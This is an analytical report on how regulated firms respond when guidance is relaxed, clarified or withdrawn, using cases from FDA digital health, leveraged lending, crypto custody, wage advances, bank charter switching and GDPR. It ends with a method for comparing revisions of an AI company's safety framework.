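During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA relaxed its requirements for digital treatments for psychiatric disorders and made clear from the start that the change was temporary. It issued the policy on 14 April 2020 without first publishing a draft. According to Covington's *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020), the policy covered digital devices for psychiatric disorders, including computerised behavioural therapy, and low-risk wellness products for mental health. Companies could sell the psychiatric devices without the usual clearance until the public health emergency ended, provided the devices did not create an undue risk.

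The emergency ended on 11 May 2023. The FDA had published a draft transition plan in December 2021 and the final version, *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023), about six weeks before the emergency ended. Goodwin's *The Long Unwinding Road* (2023) explains that companies could keep selling for a further period. The full requirements returned in November 2023, but a company whose application the FDA had accepted by then could stay on the market while the agency decided.

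Akili, which makes video games for treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, used this period to launch a new non-prescription game for adults in June 2023, a month after the emergency had ended. It obtained clearance a year later. Akili sold first and applied afterwards, as the plan allowed, rather than waiting for a revision. The plan also gave companies little reason to risk waiting for an extension, because it set a date and required them to apply if they wanted to stay on the market.

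One company's response doesn't show what most companies did. A useful count would cover every product that relied on the policy in early 2023 and record which had an application under review by November, which had switched to wellness claims and which had disappeared. The products that disappeared would need checking, since some would have failed even without regulation.

### Telling waiting from other explanations

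A company with no product may be waiting for clearer rules, or it may lack the money or skill to meet the current ones. It may never have read them, or may not expect anyone to buy the product.

A company that was waiting should move soon after a revision, faster than it could have built the product from scratch. Patents, clinical trial registrations and job advertisements from before the revision can show that work was already under way. Revisions that only clarify a requirement are especially informative, because they remove a reason to wait but do less for a company that can't afford a $24 million application. If companies move only when the requirement becomes cheaper to meet, cost was probably holding them back. This test is imperfect, because clear guidance can also save money by shortening reviews, as Stern found.

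Large companies can be stuck too. *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, quotes a project manager at a pharmaceutical company who blamed both confusing regulation and the inexperience of the company's legal and compliance staff with digital products. To an outsider, that company would appear to be waiting for the regulator. A clearer rule might help, but so might hiring staff who understand software.

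Ignorance is easier to test for, because a regulator can tell companies about a requirement without threatening them. Companies that had never heard of it should respond with questions or changes, while those waiting for the next revision will learn nothing new. Warning letters are a poor test because they inform and threaten at the same time.

Companies that already have regulatory authorisation can help show whether lack of demand is holding a product back. Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorisation for three digital treatments, for addiction and insomnia, and still filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay. If a competitor had shelved a similar product that spring and cited regulatory uncertainty, an official would have had good reason to doubt the explanation.

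An official who can question companies directly should ask what they would do if the current text stayed unchanged for another five years. A company that is really waiting for a revision will have thought about this and can usually say whether it would apply, redesign the product or give it up.

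## What firms do when guidance is clarified, reversed or withdrawn: banking and fintech

American bank supervisors keep a register of large loans shared by several lenders and update it every quarter, so researchers can see what banks did after each version of a piece of guidance. The best-measured case is the guidance on leveraged lending, which means loans to companies with a lot of debt relative to their earnings. Three regulators issued it in 2013 and clarified it in 2014, and two of them withdrew it in 2025. Banks cut back on these loans after the clarification, but there is little sign that the original text had much effect.

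### What the regulators asked for

Private equity firms often use leveraged loans to buy companies. A bank typically arranges the loan, keeps part of it and sells the rest to other lenders, which makes it a syndicated loan. This lending grew quickly after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In March 2012 three regulators proposed new guidance on it: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators received only 16 comment letters, most of them supportive, according to the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013). They issued the final version on 22 March 2013 and gave banks two months to comply.

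The regulators let each bank write its own definition of a leveraged loan but listed common signs, such as total debt of more than four times the borrower's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Debt above six times those earnings raised concerns in most industries. Supervisors would usually be satisfied if a borrower could repay at least half of its total debt within five to seven years. Some commenters feared that examiners would treat such figures as fixed limits, and the regulators replied that the repayment figure was a general guide.

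On 7 November 2014 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC published *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing March 2013 Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2014), which answered 26 questions about the guidance. Some answers were reassuring. For instance, debt of six times earnings was not a "bright line", and a loan with few conditions attached would not automatically get a bad rating. Others closed off ways around the guidance. A bank could not count only loans for buyouts and similar purposes as leveraged, and it could not exempt loans that it planned to sell or that it made through a nonbank subsidiary.

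The regulators added that they had already criticised banks for making loans that deserved a poor rating from the first day, and that examiners would test individual loans as well as policies. They presented the answers as an aid to understanding, but the answers tightened the guidance for a bank that had been counting only buyout loans.

### Who cut back, and when

*Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016) reports early results from three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They studied term loans, which a borrower takes as a fixed sum, in a commercial database of syndicated loans. They counted a loan as leveraged if its interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the standard benchmark.

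Leveraged lending peaked around the first quarter of 2013 and then declined, both in dollars and as a share of all corporate term loans. The decline was steepest at the largest banks, which a special Federal Reserve committee oversees because their failure could threaten the financial system. Nonbank lenders, such as private equity firms, increased their leveraged lending over the same period. If companies had wanted fewer risky loans, nonbanks should have lent less too.

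Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the leveraged lending guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators had clarified it. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending standards, but nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks indirectly.

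Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, used the supervisors' own register. For each quarter from late 2009 to September 2015, they calculated the share of each lender's new syndicated term loans that went to borrowers with speculative-grade credit ratings, the riskier half of the scale. They allowed for interest rates, market volatility and investors' appetite for risky bonds. The 2013 guidance had no robust effect. The banks' share of risky loans rose slightly in the guidance's first quarter, then fell sharply after November 2014.

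| Lenders | Change in the share of risky loans after the 2014 answers |
|---|---|
| All banks | Down 15 to 26 percentage points |
| US banks | Down 4 to 16 points, not always statistically significant |
| Foreign banks | Down 27 to 40 points |
| Nonbanks | Little or no change |

The results are given as ranges because the researchers looked at one, two, three and four quarters after the answers came out. For comparison, about 71% of the average bank's syndicated term loans were speculative-grade over the whole period. The reduction came from loans rated BB or B. Calem and colleagues found no effect on loans rated CCC or lower, which are the most likely to default, so banks did not simply drop their worst loans.

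### How far the studies can show cause

Both studies compare lenders before and after a date that was the same for every bank. No group of similar banks received the 2013 guidance without the 2014 answers, so anything else that happened in late 2014 could have contributed to the change in lending. For example, oil prices were collapsing, which made loans to indebted energy companies less attractive. Comparing banks with nonbanks helps, because a general shock should have affected both. But the largest banks, unlike nonbanks, were also adjusting to new capital rules.

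A change to the Federal Reserve's stress tests is unlikely to be the main reason banks cut their share of risky loans. In October 2014 the Fed announced that its next tests, which check whether large banks could survive a crisis, would include a sharp fall in the quality of corporate loans. That alone might have made banks cautious, but when Calem and colleagues tested this explanation, they found that banks outside the stress tests also cut their share.

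This result is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that mainly the largest banks reacted. The findings may differ partly because the stress tests covered more banks than the special committee did, and because the two teams measured risk differently. Calem and colleagues treated foreign banks as not directly subject to the guidance, yet these banks cut back at least as much as American banks. But regulators had applied the guidance to foreign banks with American charters when those banks both made and sold a loan in the United States. Calem and colleagues suggest that the European debt crisis may also have made foreign banks more cautious. Among the most active lenders, the difference between foreign and American banks mostly disappeared.

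Kim and colleagues have better evidence on where the loans went. Calem and colleagues used the supervisors' register, which leaves out loans that nonbanks arranged themselves, so they could easily have missed a shift to nonbanks. Their finding of little change among nonbanks therefore does not contradict Kim and colleagues' findings.

Neither study can separate the effect of the published answers from the effect of what examiners were telling banks in private. Calem and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may have concluded months of discussion between banks and their supervisors. An official who published similar answers but did not examine firms might get a much smaller response, since banks obey guidance largely because of their continuing relationship with examiners.

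### Eight years of doubt, then withdrawal

In October 2017 Congress's audit office, responding to a request from Senator Pat Toomey, concluded that the leveraged lending guidance was a general statement of policy but also a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act (GAO, 2017). The loan industry's trade body, LSTA (2017), told its members that the decision "could be big. Really big." Kramer Levin's *What's Next for the Leveraged Lending Guidance* explained to worried lenders that, under the Act, a rule can't take effect until the agency has submitted it to Congress.

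The regulators neither submitted the guidance nor withdrew it. In February 2018 the head of the OCC, Joseph Otting, said that banks could do the leveraged lending they wanted as long as they had enough capital and stayed sound. This gave banks a reason to expect lighter enforcement, though their examiners still had the 2013 text. Both studies use data from before GAO's decision, so they don't show whether banks then returned to riskier loans.

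On 5 December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC rescinded the guidance and the answers with immediate effect. OCC (2025) called them "overly restrictive" and blamed them for a large shift of leveraged lending to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues' results support the claim that the guidance caused some of this shift, but they can't show that it caused most of the growth in nonbank lending over the following decade, when low interest rates and stricter capital rules for banks also helped nonbanks.

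Another of the stated reasons is doubtful. The two regulators complained that the guidance had caught loans it was never meant to cover, including loans to companies with good credit ratings. But in 2013 commenters asked for an exemption for such borrowers, and the regulators refused, saying that prudent management "covers all loans, including those made to the most creditworthy borrowers".

The OCC and the FDIC replaced the guidance with eight general principles. Banks should still define leveraged loans for themselves and consider whether a borrower can reduce its debt over a reasonable period, but the numerical benchmarks are gone. The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025) told bank chief executives that examiners would continue to review loans and ratings. A bank can therefore keep most of its reporting systems and relax its limits on individual deals. Both regulators also promised to consult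 the public before issuing further guidance on the subject, which should give banks some warning of a reversal.

The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal that day, and Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) called it an open question whether the Federal Reserve's version had any legal effect. The law firm expected banks to compete harder with private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. Former FDIC chair Martin Gruenberg noted that some nonbank lenders are highly indebted and closely tied to banks, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. Those ties have grown over the past decade, according to a Boston Federal Reserve report described in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026). Withdrawing the guidance may bring some loans back to banks, but it doesn't undo the lending relationships that formed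 in the meantime.

### Holding crypto-assets for customers

A crypto custodian keeps customers' assets safe, mainly by guarding the secret keys needed to spend them. In July 2020 the OCC wrote that national banks could offer this service. In November 2021, under new leadership, it told them to get written clearance from their supervisors first.

The bigger obstacle was SAB 121, an accounting bulletin that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in March 2022. In it, they told companies that safeguard crypto-assets to record them on their own balance sheets, with a matching liability. Custodians normally leave customers' assets off their books. Banks generally need capital to back the assets on their balance sheets, so the bulletin made a large custody business very expensive for them. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, made the same accounting entries but did not face bank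 capital rules. It became the custodian for most of the American bitcoin funds that launched in January 2024.

U.S. Bank opened a crypto custody service for investment managers in October 2021 and suspended it after the bulletin. BNY launched its own service in October 2022 despite the bulletin, and in 2024 it obtained an exception from SEC staff for some of its business. Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, dropped its plans for a custody business in July 2023, citing the regulatory environment. State Street, another large custodian, hired a technology supplier in August 2024 and said it would offer crypto custody once U.S. regulation allowed it.

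Banks also lobbied through their trade associations, which asked the SEC in February 2024 to narrow the bulletin. GAO had already concluded that the bulletin, like the leveraged lending guidance, was a rule that should have gone to Congress. Congress voted in May 2024 to overturn the bulletin, but President Biden vetoed the resolution. The SEC's staff rescinded it on 23 January 2025, three days after Donald Trump took office, and in March the OCC dropped its demand for prior clearance.

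U.S. Bank resumed its service in September 2025. This is unusually good evidence of waiting, because the bank had a finished product, stopped offering it when the expectation changed and started again once it went away. But demand had also grown in the meantime, and the bank extended the service to bitcoin funds that had not existed when it stopped. BNY's launch shows that the bulletin did not make custody impossible for a bank willing to bear the cost and negotiate.

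### Advances on earned wages

Some companies let workers draw part of their pay before payday, often for a small fee. If the advance is legally a loan, the company may have to state the fee as a yearly rate, which can look alarmingly high. A $3 fee on $100 for one week is about 156% a year.

In November 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an advisory opinion that certain wage advances were not credit. To qualify, a company had to work through the employer and charge the worker nothing. Many companies charged for instant transfers, so the opinion did not protect them, but they kept offering advances.

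PayActiv, one of the largest providers, obtained a separate approval that covered some fees. In June 2022 the bureau told the company that it was considering ending the approval, because PayActiv had wrongly suggested that the bureau endorsed its products. PayActiv then asked the bureau to end the approval so it could change its fees quickly, apparently valuing that freedom more than the legal protection.

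In July 2024 the bureau proposed to treat these advances as loans and to count many tips and fees for faster payment as part of their cost. Its research had found that the number of advances through employers rose by more than 90% between 2021 and 2022, so legal uncertainty had not stopped the business from growing. Providers also sought protection in state law and in court. In 2023, with the industry's support, Nevada and Missouri passed laws that license providers and specify that the advances are not loans. In April 2025 DailyPay sued New York's attorney general to establish that its product was legal, shortly before she sued the company over its fees.

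The bureau withdrew the 2020 opinion in May 2025. That December it issued a more lenient one, which no longer required advances to be free, and it dropped the 2024 proposal. A provider that had rebuilt its product around annual rates in 2024 would have done work the bureau never required, though a state might still require it.

### The consumer bureau's mass withdrawal

The 2020 opinion was one of 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew on 12 May 2025. They covered subjects such as debt collection, credit reports and overdraft fees. The bureau said it wanted to reduce the burden on firms, but that it would keep reviewing the documents and might retain some. The underlying statutes stayed in force, and states and private plaintiffs could still bring many kinds of case.

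There is little good evidence on whether firms then dropped the practices they had built to meet the guidance. Many of these practices are internal, such as how a company checks a disputed credit record, and a firm has no reason to announce that it has stopped using them. Fees are easier to check, because a researcher could compare banks' published fee schedules from before and after May 2025 to see whether charges the bureau had criticised came back. Banks in states with similar rules of their own would be a useful comparison group.

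Withdrawal has a different effect when the guidance encouraged firms to do something. In August 2026 seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement encouraging lenders to offer special credit programmes for underserved communities (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). A lender with such a programme has lost a sign of official support, so it may close the programme even though nobody has ordered it to.

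### Why a clarification and an expected reversal work differently

A clarification can prompt firms to comply by making it riskier to wait. Before regulators clarified the leveraged lending guidance in November 2014, a bank could tell its examiner that it had read the guidance differently. Afterwards that excuse was much weaker, and the bank knew that examiners would test its loans. An expected reversal doesn't change the risk of waiting today, but it makes money spent on compliance more likely to be wasted.

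This second effect can be large. Take the earlier comply-or-wait example, in which compliance costs $10 million and delay saves 5% of that. A firm that is sure the expectation will last should comply now if waiting would cost it more than $500,000. If the firm sees an even chance that the authority will drop the expectation before it has to comply, that threshold rises to $5.25 million. A clarification that raised the expected cost of waiting from $300,000 to $2 million would lead the firm to comply now in the first case but not in the second.

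The test suits guidance that requires a large upfront investment. Leveraged lending is different, because a bank can tighten its standards one year and relax them the next without wasting much. Doubts about whether guidance will last should therefore delay a new computer system more than a change in lending limits.

A forecaster also needs to judge who could reverse the guidance, and how soon. The SEC's staff could withdraw their accounting bulletin without anyone else's agreement, and did so within days of a change of president. Three agencies had issued the leveraged lending guidance together, and it stayed in place for eight years after GAO's decision. When two of them withdrew it, banks under the Federal Reserve still had to work out whether the old version applied to them.

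## Checking whether firms are choosing their regulator

Since the partial withdrawal of the leveraged lending guidance, two American banks making the same loan may face different expectations, depending on their supervisor. A bank that prefers another supervisor's approach can apply to switch. Officials often suspect firms of switching to get easier treatment, but this is hard to prove because a firm can usually point to some other benefit of the move.

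### Four moves and the data that would show them

| Move | What happens | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Relocating | The firm moves its headquarters or its decision-makers | Payroll and company records, and where senior managers work |
| Choosing a licence or lead regulator | The offices stay put, but the firm changes its licence or makes a different subsidiary legally responsible | Licence applications, and the company named in the terms of service |
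| Launching elsewhere first | The firm sells a new product where rules are lighter or clearer, and may never bring it home | Approval and first-sale dates in each country, including for products that reached only one |
| Leaving the activity | The firm cuts back, and firms outside the rule take over its customers | Market shares by product and area, inside and outside the rule |

A firm that leaves an activity isn't strictly forum shopping, because it doesn't choose a regulator. The authority still can no longer monitor that activity, as happened when leveraged loans moved to nonbanks. Some AI companies have signed one government's code and declined another's, which involves none of these moves.

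### When two supervisors rate the same bank

Shopping for a lenient regulator only makes sense if regulators treat the same firm differently. Comparing the banks each regulator supervises can't easily show whether they do, since the banks may differ too. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gets around this problem by using a rule that makes supervisors take turns. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. If the bank is healthy and not too large, the state and federal supervisors alternate, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the bank doesn't choose whose turn it is.

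Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. They also made 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, the ratings that signal real concern. The gap was widest in the ratings for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

When it was the federal supervisor's turn, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns than under the other supervisor, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their accounts before the federal examiners arrived.

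Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were softer mainly because they cared about the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisors and the federal ones was about 50% wider. States that spent more on training examiners were closer to the federal standard. The study found no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

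Few banks responded by changing their charter, and banks under one supervisor were no more likely to switch than banks under the other. But more new and relocating banks appeared in states with softer supervisors. This is consistent with forum shopping, although those states may have attracted banks for other reasons.

### Banks that change supervisor

A bank that switches between a national and a state charter gets an entirely new set of supervisors. Rezende (2014) examined such switches by small and medium-sized banks between 1993 and 2012 in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at their next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks rated 3, the figures were about a third and about half.

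Ratings improved whether banks switched to a state or a national regulator, so softer state supervision can't fully explain the pattern. Rezende suggests that regulators compete for banks by treating newcomers generously. They have a financial reason to do so, because the OCC and the state regulators rely largely on fees from the banks they supervise. When JPMorgan Chase switched to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

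Regulators are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so the banks that switch may be the healthier ones. Rezende therefore used differences in fees, which can lead a bank to switch for reasons unrelated to its health. The fees depend on a bank's size and sometimes jump at particular thresholds. The effect remained, and switching raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. But this method relies on banks that moved to save on fees, so although it shows that switching improves ratings, it doesn't show that banks switch for that purpose.

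Rezende also found that switchers failed more often than other banks with the same rating. Colonial Bank switched to a state charter in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed the next year. A new supervisor can also be too generous by accident. The OCC gave Vineyard Bank a rating of 2 before the bank switched to it in 2006, apparently without knowing about some of the steps previous supervisors had taken to deal with the bank's problems.

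Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003. After excluding the third that followed mergers, he found that banks' returns held steady or rose after a switch, while their risk of failure did not increase. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because banks that switch could be about as safe as the average bank and still have better ratings than they deserve. Rosen's data also end before the financial crisis, when many weak banks failed.

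According to Rosen, bank managers usually gave different reasons for switching, saying they wanted to gain new powers, cut compliance costs or expand more easily across the country. Chase Manhattan, for example, changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance. Since the crisis, most switchers have been small banks moving to state charters. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed, said that a small bank was "more likely to get your phone call answered" by a state regulator. A bank that moves for this reason may want clearer expectations rather than lighter ones.

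### When the business moves and the banks stay

Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits, so many banking rules don't apply to them. Their share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) attributes about 60% of this growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

They used two comparisons to separate the effects of regulation and technology on the growth of shadow banks. After the crisis, banks faced new rules that shadow banks mostly escaped, so comparing the two can show the effect of regulation. Online "fintech" lenders face the same rules as other shadow banks, so comparing them can show the effect of technology. They then built a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much shadow banks would have grown if only regulation or only technology had changed.

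The local evidence supports a role for regulation. Banks lost market share where they were more exposed to new capital requirements or to lawsuits arising from the crisis. In slides on the study, Buchak and colleagues report that shadow banks gained 6.5 percentage points more market share in a county with average exposure to the lawsuits than in a county with none. The estimate shrank by about two-thirds when they controlled for the big banks' share of each county's market, so big banks may have been retreating partly for other reasons.

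The 60% figure is a rough estimate. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that a 2017 draft attributed up to 55% of the growth to regulation and 35% to technology. The estimate also relies on inferred values for the burden on banks each year. The safer conclusion is that regulation mattered more than technology. Fintech lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, so lower rates don't explain why borrowers chose them. Borrowers apparently paid more for convenience.

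An official who counted only changes of charter would have missed this shift entirely, because the banks kept their licences and made fewer loans.

### Why so many technology companies answer to Ireland

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company that handles personal data across the EU deals mainly with one lead regulator, the one in the country of its main establishment. The main establishment is normally where the company has its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts as the main establishment instead. Other regulators can object to the lead regulator's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board settles disputes. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead regulator and may have to deal with each national authority separately.

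Ireland is the lead regulator for Google and Meta, among others, and critics say the companies chose it for weak enforcement. Google had its European headquarters in Dublin by 2004 and Facebook chose the city in 2008, but the European Commission did not propose the one-stop-shop until 2012, so the dates don't support this as the reason they first located there. Ireland also offered a 12.5% corporate tax rate and an English-speaking workforce. Weak enforcement could still have been a minor attraction, because even under the earlier law, a company's location affected which country's data protection rules applied.

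Amazon had based its European business in Luxembourg, another country known for favourable tax treatment, long before the GDPR. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator fined it €746 million. If companies had mainly wanted a lenient data regulator, we might expect more of them to have gathered in one place.

Later changes in legal responsibility are more revealing. In January 2019 France's CNIL fined Google €50 million. The CNIL could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to decide how the company used the data in question. The next day, under a change it had already announced, Google made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. The offices had been in Dublin for years, so tax and language can't explain the timing. But any company would probably prefer one regulator to dozens, even a strict one, so the change shows that Google wanted a lead regulator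 without showing that it wanted a lenient one.

Companies that arrived later are a better test, because they could see how Ireland enforced the law. TikTok gave an Irish subsidiary responsibility for European users' data in 2020, and OpenAI did so in 2024. But by then Dublin also had thousands of people with experience of running such companies. To tell whether the regulator or the workforce attracted them, a researcher would need to know which other cities the companies considered and what their advisers wrote about each regulator.

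There is some evidence that the Irish regulator was more lenient in particular cases. The EDPB overruled it on Meta's advertising, and in 2023 made it add a €1.2 billion fine to its decision on Meta's data transfers to the United States. As with the American banks, two authorities judged the same company on the same facts. But the EDPB rules only when regulators disagree, so these cases probably exaggerate the usual difference.

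Facebook made a clearer move to lighter rules in 2018. Just before the GDPR took effect, it transferred responsibility for about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. It said the change had no tax implications. No users or offices moved, but the GDPR would no longer cover those users through the Irish company.

A firm whose lead regulator is in Ireland can still face regulators in other countries under some rules. The GDPR's one-stop-shop doesn't cover the ePrivacy Directive, so CNIL, the French regulator, could fine Google over its cookie banners.

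### Launching in Europe first

Until recently, makers of high-risk medical devices often launched in Europe before the United States. Grennan and Town studied this in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), using hospital data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the heart's arteries. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, which often meant running a large trial. In Europe, private bodies approved stents after checking only their safety.

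Stents sold in both markets reached European doctors 10 months before American doctors, on average. European doctors could choose from 39 stents, while American doctors had 11. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, though these made up only 23% of those European doctors used. Trials of FDA-approved stents had about 1,300 patients on average, compared with 280 for stents sold only in Europe, and recruiting the extra patients took about nine months. Testing time could therefore explain most of the delay.

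The makers of the missing products may not all have been avoiding the FDA. The stents that went into American trials were better on average from the start, so many of the others may not have been worth the cost of a trial. European patients also benefited from the stricter American rules, because their doctors learned from the trial results.

Grennan and Town estimate that American requirements were close to ideal for stents, while Europe would have gained from longer trials. Europe has since demanded more clinical evidence, under a regulation it adopted in 2017 and began to apply in 2021. If companies now launch first in the United States, that would be good evidence that the rules were why they used to launch in Europe first, unless the two markets have also changed in other ways.

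In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, about half the companies said they were giving, or would give, the EU lower priority for first approvals. This is consistent with firms choosing their regulator, but companies lobbying for easier rules have reason to exaggerate, and their answers covered plans as well as decisions. Comparing first-approval dates for the same types of device before and after 2021 would give better evidence.

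### Strict rules or changing ones

Most of this evidence concerns how strict regulators are, not how often they change their rules. The stent study compares two sets of requirements that differed throughout the period studied. Buchak and colleagues studied new burdens on banks. The lawsuits may also have made banks afraid of future penalties, but the study can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the cost.

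The bank examinations are slightly closer to the case of repeatedly revised guidance. A state-chartered bank faced a tougher or softer examiner every year or so, yet few banks left for another regulator. But the banks knew roughly when each examiner would come, whereas a firm waiting for revised guidance often knows neither the date nor the direction of the change. In Rosen's figures, switching peaked in 1995, soon after Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Banks may reconsider their regulator after a major change in the law, but that is little evidence of how repeated revisions affect them.

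Europe's device law has been both stricter and less stable. Lawmakers delayed its start by a year during the pandemic, and in 2023 they gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. A company that now launches first in the United States could be avoiding either the stricter requirements or the shifting deadlines.

The best evidence that instability drives firms away would be a firm moving from a lenient regulator that keeps revising its expectations to a stricter one that doesn't. A firm that leaves soon after its regulator relaxes a requirement is also unlikely to be escaping strictness. None of these studies looked for either pattern. According to the comply-or-wait calculations, the risk of revision should push some firms to move, but this prediction remains largely untested.

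### A test for forum shopping

United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank that serves crypto companies, shows how to test a suspected case. In August 2024 the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking ordered it to fix its controls against money laundering. In November 2025 it applied to the OCC for a national charter. Federal law generally forbids a state bank from switching to a national charter while such an order is in force, but allows it if the new regulator has a plan to deal with the problems and the current ones don't object. Neither objected, and the OCC approved the switch in May 2026.

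1. Check whether the move changes who makes the decisions. Here it did. The bank kept its offices, but the OCC became its main supervisor.
2. Compare the date of the firm's decision with the date of the expectation. A firm can't have moved to escape a rule that nobody had yet proposed. United Texas Bank applied 15 months after the order, so the order could have been a reason.
3. List the other benefits, and find out whether the firm could have had them without moving. Bankers Digest's *United Texas Bank Nurtures a Digital Future with Conversion to National Charter* mentions trust powers and custody of digital assets. An official would need to check which of these the bank could have obtained with its Texas charter.
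4. Find firms with the same commercial reasons to move but no dispute with their regulator. If banks with clean records and similar customers are just as keen on national charters, the order explains little.
5. Compare how the old and new regulators treat the firm. In the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026), the agency required the bank to accept a "substantively similar" order and to set limits for its foreign bank customers. But in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the new order appeared to drop separate requirements on corporate governance.
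6. Ask whether the firm wanted lighter rules or more predictable ones. Internal papers may show this. Otherwise, look at whether the new regulator is more lenient, and how often each has revised its expectations.

The timing is consistent with forum shopping, but the bank also had commercial reasons to move, and the OCC kept most of the pressure on it. An official shouldn't conclude from this that the bank moved to escape supervision. In *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) argued that the bank had not made a compelling case for an exception to the rule against switching regulators while under an order. He may well be right, because the rule has to deter other banks too, whatever this one's motives were.

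## Comparing two versions of an AI company's safety framework

United Texas Bank needed the OCC's permission to change supervisors, but an AI company that finds its voluntary safety framework too demanding can rewrite it. At Anthropic, this requires only a decision by the company's board.

Such a company knows whether a revision is coming. It weighs the cost of a promised safeguard against the cost of withdrawing the promise, which comes mostly from bad publicity, disillusioned staff and wary customers. If the safeguard would cost $100 million and withdrawing the promise would cost $60 million, the company withdraws the promise. If outsiders could easily see what had changed and why, and this raised the cost of withdrawing to $120 million, the company would pay for the safeguard.

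A company often learns how hard a promise will be to keep only when its models get close to the threshold where the promise applies. Amendments made to escape a promise should therefore cluster just before that point. But a company acting in good faith would amend at the same time, because that is when its staff first try to apply the text to a real model. Readers can use the dates of amendments to choose which ones to examine more closely, but not to determine why the company made them.

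### The procedure

1. Save both full texts. Anthropic keeps its earlier versions online and provides marked-up comparisons for several small amendments, but none for version 3.0, its largest rewrite.
2. Mark every change, including those in footnotes and definitions. After a complete rewrite, comparison software is little help because almost every line differs. It is better to list each commitment in the old text and look for it in the new one.
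3. Classify each change as tighter, looser, clearer, moved from commitment to recommendation, or removed. To tell a clarification from a real change, try to think of a model or practice that would pass under one version and fail under the other. Watch for "will" turning into "aim to" or "may".
4. Set the date beside the company's model releases and test results.
5. Read the company's explanation last, so that its labels don't influence the classification. Then ask whether the reason fits the change, its size and its timing.

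### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a change log that goes back to the first version. The table classifies the main changes, using that log and, for version 3.0, Williams and Freund's account.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Maximum interval between evaluations doubled | Looser |
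| | | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| | | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Removed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders left out of the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Implied promise to pause dropped | Removed |
| | | Security against state-level thieves | Moved to recommendation |
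| | | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Tighter |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Mostly clearer |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The company's oversight trust can demand outside reviews | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons revised | Unclear from the log |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed | Looser |
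| | | Fewer staff see unredacted risk reports | Looser |
| | | Company must disclose that it has redacted a report | Tighter |

Version 3.4 was still current on 12 November 2026, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) linked to it as the company's policy. Counting the labels would be misleading because the promise to pause mattered far more than a rule about disclosing redactions.

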